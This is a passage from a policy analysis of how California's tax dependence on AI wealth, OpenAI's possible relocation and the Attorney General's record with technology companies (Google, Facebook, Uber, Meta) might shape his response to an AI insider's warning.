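Most of the $14 billion probably doesn't come from frontier AI companies. Briefly's *The 'lone bright spot' for California's economy is looking shaky* lists the 12 companies that the 2025 estimate covered. They include Google and Meta, but also Apple, Cisco, Intel, PayPal and several chipmakers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. An Attorney General could therefore anger OpenAI without putting most of that revenue at risk, unless a case against it frightened investors in the whole industry.

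Anthropic's contribution will probably grow. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in shares (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If employers withhold at about 10 per cent, the $1 billion in tax from the IPO implies about $10 billion of taxable stock pay, or only 4 per cent of the $232 billion. California will collect tax on some of the rest as employees sell, but those who live in other states may owe it little or nothing.

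The Department of Finance left the SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs out of its May forecast because it couldn't predict when they would happen, what the companies would be worth or how much of the employees' stock would become taxable. The budget therefore didn't depend on any of these companies selling shares on time.

The state's forecasters worry much more about a stock market crash. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office wrote that the stock market boom appears to be a speculative bubble. It projects a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28 under its main forecast, and annual deficits of more than $30 billion if the market crashes in 2027. The office had warned in May that a repeat of the dot-com bust could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall. LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) describes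 how a fall in Nvidia's shares in November was enough to raise concern about the state budget.

### From revenue to the Attorney General's decision

California clearly depends on AI wealth, but that alone doesn't give Attorney General Rob Bonta a reason to ignore an insider's warning. For that dependence to deter him, acting on the warning would have to reduce the state's revenue noticeably, and the loss would have to hurt him or someone whose support he wants. He would also have to expect that harm and care about it enough to hold back.

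Most enforcement would probably not reduce the state's tax revenue much. A penalty of a few million dollars wouldn't change what a leading AI company is worth. A court order to stop releasing a model could, but some of the company's customers would go to a competitor. OpenAI's main American competitors, for example, are also based in California. If OpenAI's customers moved to Google or Anthropic, the state may collect much of the same tax from those companies' employees instead.

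A case just before an IPO could affect state revenue more. The Department of Finance noted that companies can withdraw an IPO if they think investors are offering too little, and a public investigation could lower the price investors will pay. The investigation could therefore delay or shrink a payment like the $1 billion from Anthropic. An insider's warning would also be especially useful to investors then, so an Attorney General who waited for the IPO to go through would protect the state's revenue at the expense of people buying the shares.

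Even if California lost tax revenue, the consequences wouldn't fall mainly on Bonta. The governor and the Legislature have to balance the budget, and voters are more likely to blame them for a deficit. The governor could single out the Attorney General's office for cuts, but that would be a political choice, not an automatic result of lower revenue.

The pressure is more likely to come from people who need the tax revenue. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reported that Gavin Newsom's last budget used AI revenue to delay major health care cuts, especially for undocumented immigrants. Those cuts take effect next year unless Xavier Becerra finds new funding. Legislators who want to protect that care, and health care unions whose members provide it, have reason to worry about anything that might reduce tax revenue. Bonta would want the support of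 both groups in a crowded Democratic primary. There is no well-known example of either group asking him to spare an AI company, and they may see a lawsuit against one company as a remote threat to revenue compared with a market crash.

### OpenAI's possible move out of California

The best evidence that relocation can enter an Attorney General's thinking comes from 2025, when OpenAI wanted Bonta to accept its restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California according to the Wall Street Journal*, the Journal reported in September that the company's leaders had discussed leaving if the state obstructed the plan. About $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring. OpenAI responded that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory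 Heat* (2025).

These reports don't show that OpenAI threatened Bonta. Executives discuss many options they never pursue, and the company denied planning to move. But once the story was public, Bonta knew a move was possible without OpenAI having to tell him.

About seven weeks later, Bonta announced that he wouldn't oppose the restructuring. His statement, quoted in TipRanks' *California AG says will not oppose OpenAI's recapitalization plan*, listed the concessions his office had won, including "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". He added that California companies could "grow and thrive AND protect our people".

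In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of its nonprofit and its new for-profit company in California, but this promise is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, but the agreement gives him no explicit veto.

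The agreement also sets no minimum number of employees in California. Income tax depends mostly on where people live and work, so the state could lose much of the tax revenue if OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco but moved most of its engineers to Texas. If Bonta's main aim had been to protect state revenue, a promise about jobs would have been more useful than one about headquarters.

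The agreement's preamble states that OpenAI will hire more people in California and "generate material local and state tax revenue". It also credits the company with more than $1 billion a year in positive economic impact on the state. Documents about enforcement decisions rarely mention a company's economic value to California. But the preamble also describes OpenAI as "excited" to deepen its commitment to the state, which sounds more like the company's publicity than a state lawyer's reasoning, and preambles don't usually create binding duties.

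Bonta also had a legal reason to want OpenAI to stay, because his office can supervise a charity more easily when the charity and its records are in California. According to the agreement, the state's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. A move therefore might not have freed OpenAI from his review, but it could have led to a long dispute over who had authority.

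The episode shows that Bonta wanted OpenAI to stay and thought the public would want it too, but not that he gave up anything to get the promise. OpenAI had already said publicly that it had no plans to leave, so it gave up little by promising to stay, and Bonta could present the promise as a victory.

Bonta's lawsuit in November 2026 is evidence against a strong effect of tax revenue on enforcement. He sued when the state depended even more on taxes on technology stock pay than it had in 2025, and when the Legislative Analyst's Office was about to publish its latest warning of a crash. He might have acted sooner or asked for more if the state had needed the money less, but no public evidence suggests this.

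### What would a departure cost?

The state's possible loss can be compared with the penalties it might win. This example starts with the $14 billion a year that California withholds on stock pay at ten large technology companies, and supposes that a lawsuit causes some of the employees to leave. It assumes that:

- the state loses the same share of the $14 billion as the share of stock pay that leaves;
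- nobody in California replaces the people who go;
- share prices stay the same; and
- the state loses no other tax, although in reality it would also lose tax on salaries and capital gains.

The departure rates are invented to show the scale, and the customer count in the last row is also hypothetical. The penalties are legal maximums.

| Event | State's loss or maximum penalty | How often |
|---|---|---|
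| 1% of the stock pay leaves | $140 million lost | Every year |
| 5% leaves | $700 million lost | Every year |
| 10% leaves | $1.4 billion lost | Every year |
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million penalty | Once |
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations | $200,000 penalty | Once |
| Unfair Competition Law, 400,000 misled customers | $1 billion penalty | Once |

If the ten companies paid equal amounts, a 10 per cent loss would mean one of them moving all its staff out of California, and a 5 per cent loss would mean one moving half. Either would be an extreme reaction to a lawsuit over safety practices.

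The table overstates the financial risk of enforcement because it compares a penalty with a departure that may never happen. If a lawsuit raised the chance of the 5 per cent loss by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $7 million a year. That is still seven times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, so an Attorney General who cared only about revenue would seldom enforce the act. But SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, and its penalties were never likely to cover the cost of losing a large employer.

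The $700 million loss would also be small relative to the whole budget, at about 0.3 per cent of the around $232 billion the state was forecast to spend in 2025–26, according to Briefly. If every program were cut by the same percentage, the Attorney General's office would lose that share of its funding. By comparison, the Department of Finance estimated that a sustained stock market fall of more than 20 per cent in 2026 could reduce revenue by $15 billion to $20 billion over its forecast period, even without a recession.

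The office could gain from a case that costs the state money. Under the Unfair Competition Law, half of a penalty that the Attorney General wins goes to the county where the court enters the judgment. The other half goes into a state fund for the office's consumer protection work, although the Legislature has to approve the spending. A few million dollars could pay for several lawyers, while any loss of tax revenue would be spread across the whole state budget.

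A departure might hurt Bonta's political career more than the state's finances. Losing 1 per cent of the stock pay would barely affect state revenue, but it would be national news if OpenAI announced a move to Texas and blamed him. An opponent in a later race could use the announcement in attack ads, whether or not the lawsuit was the real reason for the move.

### Would founders and employees leave?

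An AI company that left California to escape a lawsuit could lose some of its best researchers. Many employees have families, homes and friends in the Bay Area, and those who refuse to move can look for work at a competing lab nearby. The company would also remain subject to California's consumer laws for what it sells to Californians, so leaving would hurt the state without giving the company much protection.

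California taxes stock pay that people earned while working in the state, even if they receive the shares after moving away, so some of this revenue would continue for years. But the tax on gains from shares people already own generally depends on where they live when they sell. A founder who moves to Nevada before selling $10 billion of shares could therefore cost California far more than the departure of hundreds of engineers.

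Founders have a much stronger reason to leave California over taxes than over a safety investigation. Proposition 40, which voters rejected in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth. *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (Kaplow, 2026) reported that opponents argued the tax would drive the wealthy out of the state. While the measure was pending, the firms of two well-known California investors announced new offices in other states, according to Business Report's *Roundup*. The firms didn't mention the tax, and opening an office elsewhere doesn't mean leaving California. But a founder worth $10 billion would have personally owed about $500 million. A penalty against the founder's company would usually cost the founder much less.

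The vote on Proposition 40 gives mixed evidence about how voters would react to a company's threat to leave. Voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also passed a measure that makes such taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The threat of losing rich taxpayers may have persuaded some voters. But opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and Newsom also opposed the tax, so 47.2 per cent is a fairly strong result for its supporters.

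On the same ballot, voters approved Proposition 3, which made an existing tax on high incomes permanent. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) contrasted the two results. Many Californians apparently want the state to collect more from people who have made fortunes in AI, if the tax is on income. An Attorney General who acted against an AI company could appeal to those voters, although they may not support a lawsuit over safety testing just because they support a tax.

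Reliance on AI revenue could also be a reason to enforce the law. If an AI model caused a disaster, investors might sell AI stocks across the industry, and California would lose tax revenue from companies that had done nothing wrong. An Attorney General who acted on an early warning and prevented the disaster could save the state billions of dollars. But voters would notice if the company moved to Texas and would not see the crash that had been prevented, so the Attorney General would get little credit.

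## How has the office treated technology companies before?

California was home to Google, Apple and Facebook, and taxed their employees' stock pay, long before it had frontier AI companies. The office's older technology cases therefore show how three Attorneys General dealt with rich local companies. Kamala Harris mostly negotiated with them. Xavier Becerra was slow to act against Google but quick to sue Uber and Lyft. Rob Bonta has sued Amazon, Meta and TikTok.

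The table compares eight confrontations. The delay is the time from the event that drew attention to the problem until the office sued, settled or went to court. Choosing that event takes some judgement, especially for the app stores and Amazon, where concern grew gradually.

| Case | Trigger | Action | Delay | Led or followed? | Time to next Attorney General election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
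| App stores and privacy (Harris) | Apps collecting data without a privacy policy | Agreement, February 2012 | No clear start | Led | 32 months | Stores changed how they list apps; no money |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica (Becerra, then Bonta) | News reports, March 2018 | Court petition over subpoenas, November 2019 | 20 months | Acted alone, after others | 36 months | $50 million and an injunction, March 2026 |
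| Google's market power (Becerra) | Other states' investigation, September 2019 | Motion to join federal suit, December 2020 | 15 months | Followed | 23 months | Court found an illegal search monopoly in 2024 and ordered changes in 2025 |
| Uber and Lyft drivers (Becerra) | New employment law, January 2020 | Suit, May 2020 | 4 months | Led, with three cities | 30 months | Injunction, then a ballot measure in the companies' favor |
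| Amazon's prices (Bonta) | Suit by Washington, D.C., May 2021 | Suit, September 2022 | 16 months | Early, but not first | 2 months | Still awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Google's location data (Bonta) | News report, August 2018 | Suit and settlement, September 2023 | 61 months | Acted alone, after 40 states settled | 38 months | $93 million and clearer disclosures |
| Meta and children (Bonta) | Reports on Frances Haugen's documents, September 2021 | Suit, October 2023 | 25 months | Co-led | 36 months | Up to $17 billion for all the states, and new limits for minors |
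| TikTok and children (Bonta) | States' investigation, March 2022 | Suit, October 2024 | 31 months | Co-led | 25 months | Suit continuing in November 2025 |

Excluding the app stores, the median delay is 20 months. Bonta sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face incident, which is very fast for the office.

Of the eight cases in the table, only the Amazon suit came in the last year before an election for Attorney General. If elections did not affect timing, a quarter of the cases, or two, would fall in that year on average, but more than a third of the time chance would produce one or none. The table therefore gives no sign that Attorneys General save technology cases for election season or avoid them then.

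### Harris and the app stores

In February 2012 Harris reached an agreement with the six companies that ran the main app stores: Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. California law already required online services that collected personal information to post a privacy policy, but many apps had none. The companies agreed to include a place for the privacy policy in each app's listing, so that people could read it before downloading, and to let users report apps that broke the rules.

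Harris thus changed the whole app market without a lawsuit and with little burden on the big companies, since app developers had to do most of the work. When she did go to court later that year, she sued Delta Air Lines, an Atlanta company, over its app. A judge dismissed the case because federal airline law overrode the state's claim.

Harris had legal and practical reasons to make a deal with the app stores, though an Attorney General who wanted to stay friendly with Silicon Valley might have done the same. The law required whoever ran a service to post a policy, so she had a much better legal claim against an app maker than against Apple. A deal with the stores was probably also the easiest way to reach hundreds of thousands of apps.

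### Why California stayed out of the Google investigation

On 9 September 2019, attorneys general from 48 states announced a joint investigation into whether Google was abusing its dominance in online advertising. Only California and Alabama stayed out. California's absence puzzled experts because the state had one of the country's most aggressive antitrust teams, according to *48 States Are Probing Google On Antitrust Grounds. Why Isn't California?* (Hussain, 2019). A Republican Assembly member called the state's absence "embarrassing".

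Becerra wouldn't say why his office stayed out of a public investigation that almost every other state had joined. His spokesman told Fox Business that California was "deeply concerned" about anticompetitive behavior but could not "confirm or deny any pending or potential investigation". That explains why the office said nothing about its own work, but not why it didn't join the other states.

Other people suspected political motives. Hussain reported that Google's political committee had given $23,000 to Becerra's campaigns for Congress between 2010 and 2016, and Google $30,300 to his 2018 campaign for Attorney General. The second figure is about twice what one donor could legally give him for that race, so it probably combines several donors. These are small sums for a statewide politician. Becerra was also asking the Legislature at the time to let consumers sue companies that ignored their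 privacy requests, which would have cost Google far more than it gave him.

William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "we have to assume this was a political decision". He speculated that the decision came from someone above Becerra, which would presumably mean Governor Gavin Newsom. This is the closest anyone has come to claiming that a governor held the office back from a technology company, but Kovacic had no inside knowledge of the decision and offered no evidence.

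The office may have wanted to run its own case. In July 2020 Politico reported that California had opened a separate antitrust investigation of Google. An office with enough lawyers can gain from working alone, since it controls the timing and doesn't have to share the proceeds. But if this was the plan in 2019, the office apparently took another ten months to start the investigation.

The Google location-data case shows how a state can gain by staying out of a joint settlement. In August 2018 the Associated Press revealed that Google stored people's movements even after they had turned off the Location History setting. Forty states settled with the company in November 2022 for $391.5 million. California wasn't one of them, but this clearly wasn't another favor to a local company, since Bonta announced a separate $93 million settlement ten months later. That was nearly a quarter of what the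 forty states had won together, though California has many more people than the average state and would have expected a larger share anyway.

### Three cases in six days

California did not act against Google's market power until 11 December 2020, when Becerra asked to join a federal lawsuit over its search engine. The Trump administration and eleven states, all with Republican attorneys general, had filed the suit on 20 October. *California files to join U.S. antitrust lawsuit against Google* (Shepardson and Bose, 2020) reports that Becerra was the first Democrat to support it openly. He told the court in his filing that California was "not seeking to add any new facts or claims".

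The state therefore took on little work or risk. Waiting also spared Becerra from helping the Trump administration two weeks before a presidential election. Many other Democratic attorneys general also waited, and joined a separate suit against Google later in December, so the delay probably had more to do with party than with Becerra's donors or local employers.

Becerra's career gave him another reason to act then. On 7 December, President-elect Joe Biden announced him as the nominee for health secretary, a job that required Senate approval. The Wall Street Journal suggested that joining the Google case could help placate Republican critics, according to PYMNTS's *California wants to join the DOJ's Google antitrust case*. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra Moves to Join Federal Lawsuit Against Google* (2020) mentions that he also joined an antitrust suit against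 Facebook on 9 December. On 14 December, he asked a court to make Amazon comply with subpoenas about COVID-19 in its warehouses, according to the department's *Attorney General Becerra Petitions Court to Compel Amazon to Comply* (2020).

Becerra took three actions against technology giants in six days while he was a nominee, but the timing doesn't necessarily mean he was trying to improve his reputation. He didn't choose all of the dates. Dozens of states filed the Facebook suit together, on the same day as a federal one, and Amazon's warehouses were an urgent problem in the pandemic's worst winter. People who are about to leave a job also tend to finish pending work.

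### Facebook's subpoenas

While critics were asking why Becerra had stayed out of the Google investigation, his office was secretly investigating Facebook. In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. California sent Facebook a subpoena that year. The investigation became public in November 2019, when Becerra asked a San Francisco court to enforce the state's demands.

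Becerra blamed Facebook for the delay, saying the company took more than a year to respond to the first subpoena (NPR, 2019). The state also complained that Facebook hadn't tried to search the email of its two top executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook answered that it had cooperated extensively and handed over hundreds of thousands of documents. Both accounts can be true, because a company can produce that many documents and still leave out the most important ones.

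Going to court seems to have helped, since the office got its documents about nine months after it made the dispute public. The state sent a third subpoena in February 2020, and the two sides negotiated over what Facebook would produce. In August, after Facebook said it had finished the agreed searches, a judge dismissed the petition but left the state free to file again, according to MLex's *Facebook hit with additional subpoena in California privacy probe*.

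Yet the case then took more than five years to end. In March 2026 a court ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $50 million for allegedly deceiving people about who could see their Facebook data. PPC Land's *California court signs 50m Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* reports that the company must also follow detailed rules on sharing data with app developers. The judgment covers the same kind of conduct as the 2018 scandal, so it appears to result from that investigation. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it took in $50 million every two hours or so.

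The case lasted eight years, through two elections for Attorney General and beyond Becerra's time in office, so its length is hard to attribute to elections or one politician's ambition. Low priority or a shortage of lawyers would explain it, but Facebook's slowness explains only the early part. The secrecy also makes the office easy to misjudge. In October 2019, an outsider would have concluded that California was doing nothing about Cambridge Analytica.

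### Uber, Lyft and Amazon

The fastest action in the table also threatened local companies most directly. AB 5, a law that took effect in January 2020, made it much harder for California employers to treat workers as independent contractors, but Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers that way. In May, Becerra and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued both companies, and in August a judge ordered them to reclassify the drivers. The companies, both based in San Francisco, warned that they would have to suspend service statewide, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

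The companies then joined other app companies in spending about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. About 59 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020. The state could still pursue claims about earlier years, but it could no longer achieve its main goal. Even when an Attorney General wins in court, a company with enough money can therefore get the law changed through a ballot measure.

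Unions had fought hard for AB 5, so the suit against Uber and Lyft pleased a group that matters in Democratic primaries. This is good evidence that an Attorney General will confront large local employers when an organized group wants him to. But the case was also unusually easy to prepare. The way the companies classified their drivers was public, and the main dispute was about what the law required, so the office didn't need an insider or a two-year fight over documents.

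Bonta's September 2022 suit against Amazon is the case here most consistent with an electoral motive, because he filed it eight weeks before his first statewide election. He accused the company of using its contracts to stop sellers from offering lower prices on other websites. Amazon was popular with shoppers, but its headquarters were in Seattle, and lower prices are easy to campaign on.

However, the press had reported in 2020, before Bonta took office, that California was investigating Amazon. He also won the election by 18 points. Filing early brought some legal risk, too. A judge had already dismissed a similar suit by the attorney general of Washington, D.C., and the federal government didn't sue Amazon over its market power until a year later.

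### Frances Haugen and the Meta case

The Meta case is the office's closest precedent for acting on an insider's evidence. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, left the company in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, some of which described research on how Instagram affected teenagers. She gave documents to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021.

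In October, Haugen's lawyers shared some of the documents with the attorneys general's offices in California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to GigaLaw's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials* (2021). On 18 November, about nine weeks after the first stories, Bonta announced a nationwide investigation led by eight states, including all five that had received the documents. The documents may have persuaded those offices to lead, or the lawyers may have picked offices that were already interested.

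California had shown some interest before Haugen came forward. In May 2021 Bonta and 43 other attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (2021). Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) treats that plan as the origin of the investigation. But Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who helped lead the case, traced it to Haugen's disclosures, CNN (2023) reported.

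Haugen seems to have changed the grounds for acting against the company. The letter in May was a request to abandon a future product because it might harm children. The investigation in November concerned whether the company had broken consumer protection law by promoting an existing product that it knew to be harmful. Bonta's announcement relied on reports that Meta's own research linked Instagram to depression, eating disorders and suicide among young people.

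### What the documents added to the case

Haugen's documents helped with the hardest part of a deception case, showing what a company knew. A company that tells parents its product is safe may believe it and be wrong, but the same statement looks deceptive if its own researchers had already told it about the harm. Weiser told LAist that the documents had revealed what Meta knew about young people on Facebook and Instagram.

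Haugen's documents also gave investigators a good idea of what else to ask for. A state can demand only records it can describe, and an outsider wouldn't know which research teams existed or what they had studied. Nobody has published the subpoenas alongside the documents, so we can't tell how many demands came from them. But such guidance is probably among the most valuable things an insider can provide, even when the documents aren't enough to prove a case.

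The publication of Haugen's leak also let Bonta explain the case to the public while most of the state's own evidence was secret. When 33 states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, much of their complaint was temporarily sealed because it used confidential material from the investigation. In announcing the suit, the California Department of Justice could still quote an internal document that the Journal had published, which called young users "a valuable but untapped audience".

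The states needed much more than her documents, though. They investigated for 23 months before suing, and the trial began almost three years after that. Another former employee, Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted (Ruwitch 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety*). The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about a feature that reminded teenagers to take a break. They said he had promoted it publicly although few teenagers used it. Hughes (2026, *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*) credits former employees in general, as well as the whistleblowers who took documents.

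The investigation of TikTok offers a rough comparison. The same eight states led it for similar reasons, but it didn't start with a leak like Haugen's. They sued 31 months after announcing the investigation, eight months longer than they took with Meta. TikTok also resisted their demands for evidence, and in March 2023 Bonta supported an effort to make it hand over subpoenaed material. The shorter Meta investigation is what one would expect if Haugen's leak saved time, but two cases can't establish how much it saved.

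Leaks can also make later evidence harder to get. Two former Meta researchers told Congress in 2025 that after Haugen's disclosures, the company changed how it used attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The attorney general of Washington, D.C. cited their testimony in a dispute over documents, according to MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025). An AI company that expects a leak could likewise send its safety research through its lawyers, so the next insider would have less evidence that a court would accept.

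### The part of the warning that the states used

Haugen had worked mainly on misinformation in poorer countries. She told LAist she worried that misinformation there "leads to ethnic violence". The states built their case on children in the United States instead, and Haugen said she hadn't imagined her disclosures would lead to such a large lawsuit.

Politics would favor that choice, since California parents can vote for attorney general and people in Ethiopia or Myanmar can't. The law favored it just as strongly, because a state attorney general has little authority over violence abroad and federal law protects platforms from many claims about what their users post. Children in California were within Bonta's jurisdiction, a federal law protects the data of children under 13, and the states could compare Meta's public statements about children's safety with its own research.

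Suing Meta with other states was also unusually safe politically. The coalition included both Republicans and Democrats, and by 2023 most of the country's attorneys general had sued the company. Each state could share the cost of the work and the blame for a defeat, which would appeal equally to a cautious politician and to an office short of lawyers.

California's share of the work is less certain. Bonta's office says he co-led the coalition, while the Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* credits Weiser and Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti with leading the investigation. Both offices have an interest in claiming credit. By the trial, California was clearly doing a large share of the work, because it was one of only four states that argued the case in court, along with Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

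### What the states won

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta agreed to settle eight days later. The terms include:

- a payment of up to $17 billion over ten years, with $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for California;
- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- a ban on showing minors how many likes a post has, and on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
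- a court order against false statements about safety features; and
- an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general.

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge later approved the deal after pressing the lawyers on its details. The payment averages $1.7 billion a year, a little under 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to Instagram may matter more to the company than the money. The auditor is especially relevant to frontier AI because legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, but Bonta obtained one from Meta by going to trial.

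Haugen's documents were only part of the reason Meta settled. Fox Business reported that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in a case about misleading users and child sexual exploitation, and that the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in a private suit over social media addiction. Before the Oakland trial, Bonta told NPR that if the trend continued, "they'll lose again". Meta had also failed in June to get the Oakland case thrown out, and an appeals court had refused to stop the trial.

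New Mexico, acting alone, won about $175 per resident, compared with roughly $40 to $55 per resident for California's share of the settlement it reached with 50 partners. The cases aren't directly comparable, and New Mexico's verdict was open to appeal.

Bonta announced the settlement ten weeks before he stood for re-election, but the $17 billion gave both sides much stronger reasons to settle than the election did. The court had set the trial date, Meta had to agree to the terms, and Bonta was going to win anyway. The settlement was still excellent publicity, as it combined money for the state, rules that parents can understand and a company that many people distrust.

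Bonta's suit against TikTok is less advanced. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Department of Justice, 2025) described it as ongoing in November 2025. Under the Meta settlement, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours if other platforms, such as TikTok, accept similar terms. TikTok has instead joined Google and Meta in suing to block AB 1709, a September 2026 California law that restricts social media features for users under 16, according to State AG Report. Bonta's office has to respond to those suits, which leaves fewer lawyers for cases it chooses to bring.

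### Politics, lawyers or evidence?

In the cases where California moved willingly against technology companies, an organized group or a large part of the public already wanted action. Unions supported the suit against Uber and Lyft, and parents in both parties worried about Instagram and TikTok. Antitrust and data privacy had no comparable group of supporters, and the delays in those cases were often long. Loyalty to local companies explains this record poorly, because California was slow against Facebook and Google but quick against Uber and Lyft, and it took Meta to trial.

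The type of evidence explains the differences about as well. The office needed four months with Uber and Lyft, where the facts were public, but years when the proof was inside a company, including 61 months to settle with Google over location data. Haugen's documents made some of the proof in the Meta case public. A warning from a frontier AI company would often concern facts only the company knows, so without documents the office could be slow even if its politics favored action.

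Staffing is the hardest explanation to check. By September 2019 Becerra had sued the Trump administration more than 50 times, and those cases also needed lawyers. But an office can hire specialists or reassign them, and the Attorney General decides which cases get them, so a real shortage of lawyers can still reflect a political choice.

None of these cases shows what the office does with a warning that stays private. Haugen had gone to a national newspaper before her lawyers sent documents to California, and Bonta announced his investigation after weeks of news coverage and a Senate hearing. Reporters and other attorneys general would have noticed if he had done nothing, but they wouldn't know about an ignored call to the hotline.

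An attorney general can also lose a good case by waiting. In 2021 a federal judge dismissed the antitrust suit that Becerra and other attorneys general had filed against Facebook the previous December. The judge ruled that the states had waited too long to challenge the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

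## Why did the office bargain with OpenAI in 2025 and sue it in 2026?

In October 2025 Rob Bonta accepted OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, in return for promises about safety and its charitable purpose. Thirteen months later he sued the company, calling it a public nuisance and asking the court to make it give up profits. The two decisions are unusually good to compare because they involved the same Attorney General, the same company and most of the same laws. But the first dispute was mainly about who would own and control OpenAI, while the second was about a cyberattack. OpenAI also needed Bonta's acceptance in 2025, and much less from him in 2026.

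### The petition over OpenAI's charitable assets

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit with shares in the business. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, unions and foundations asked Bonta to stop the plan.

San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that a California charity holds all its assets in trust for its charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had been violating that trust for years. It also argued that the law requires the Attorney General to protect such assets. Even if that was right, a court would be very unlikely to order him to sue over a particular deal, so in practice he could still choose whether to sue.

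More than fifty organizations signed. According to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, they wanted Bonta to halt the plan until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, put the assets at more than $300 billion, about what investors thought all of OpenAI was worth that spring. The nonprofit's own share was probably worth much less, because investors and employees already had claims on much of the company's future profits.

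In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most controversial part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and to the offices of Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Bonta had helped win an important concession without suing, though the petition and the publicity around it must have helped too.

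In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board about the safety of children. *California and Delaware Attorneys General Investigate OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*, by the online writer thoughtpeddler, describes a meeting with the company and a formal letter about growing reports of harm. They could link child safety to the restructuring because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to develop AI that benefits humanity, and products that hurt children would be hard to reconcile with that purpose. Later that month, after talking with Sam Altman, Bonta said the company had been responsive, Bloomberg Law reported. It may have been, but Bonta was also still negotiating with it, and a friendly remark carried little risk for him.

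### What Bonta accepted

On 28 October 2025 Bonta and Jennings announced that they would not oppose the restructuring. Besides OpenAI's promise to stay in California, the main terms were:

- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company and appoints its directors;
- on questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns;
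- a safety committee of the nonprofit can order changes to a model or stop its release; and
- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before it makes certain major changes.

The foundation also received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. The petitioners had wanted the money to go to independent nonprofits, but it stayed with a foundation whose directors nearly all also sat on the company's board. These directors therefore had to supervise themselves, and the safety committee was part of OpenAI, however strong its formal powers.

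Bonta may have gained more from the 2025 agreement than he would have from a lawsuit. A judge could have blocked the restructuring, but probably wouldn't have written a rule that puts OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. A trial could also have taken years, and the state might have lost. The agreement's weakness is that somebody has to check whether OpenAI keeps it, and OpenAI holds much of the information needed to do that.

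The coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, approached Bonta again in May 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It asked him to review whether the foundation was independent enough and whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. Teri Olle, who directs one of the coalition's member groups, said in an Economic Security Project press release that Bonta needed to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". The Sacramento Bee reported that the coalition also asked whether OpenAI had withheld details of its contract with the chipmaker Cerebras from Bonta's office. If OpenAI had, Bonta might have accepted the restructuring without knowing about a conflict of interest.

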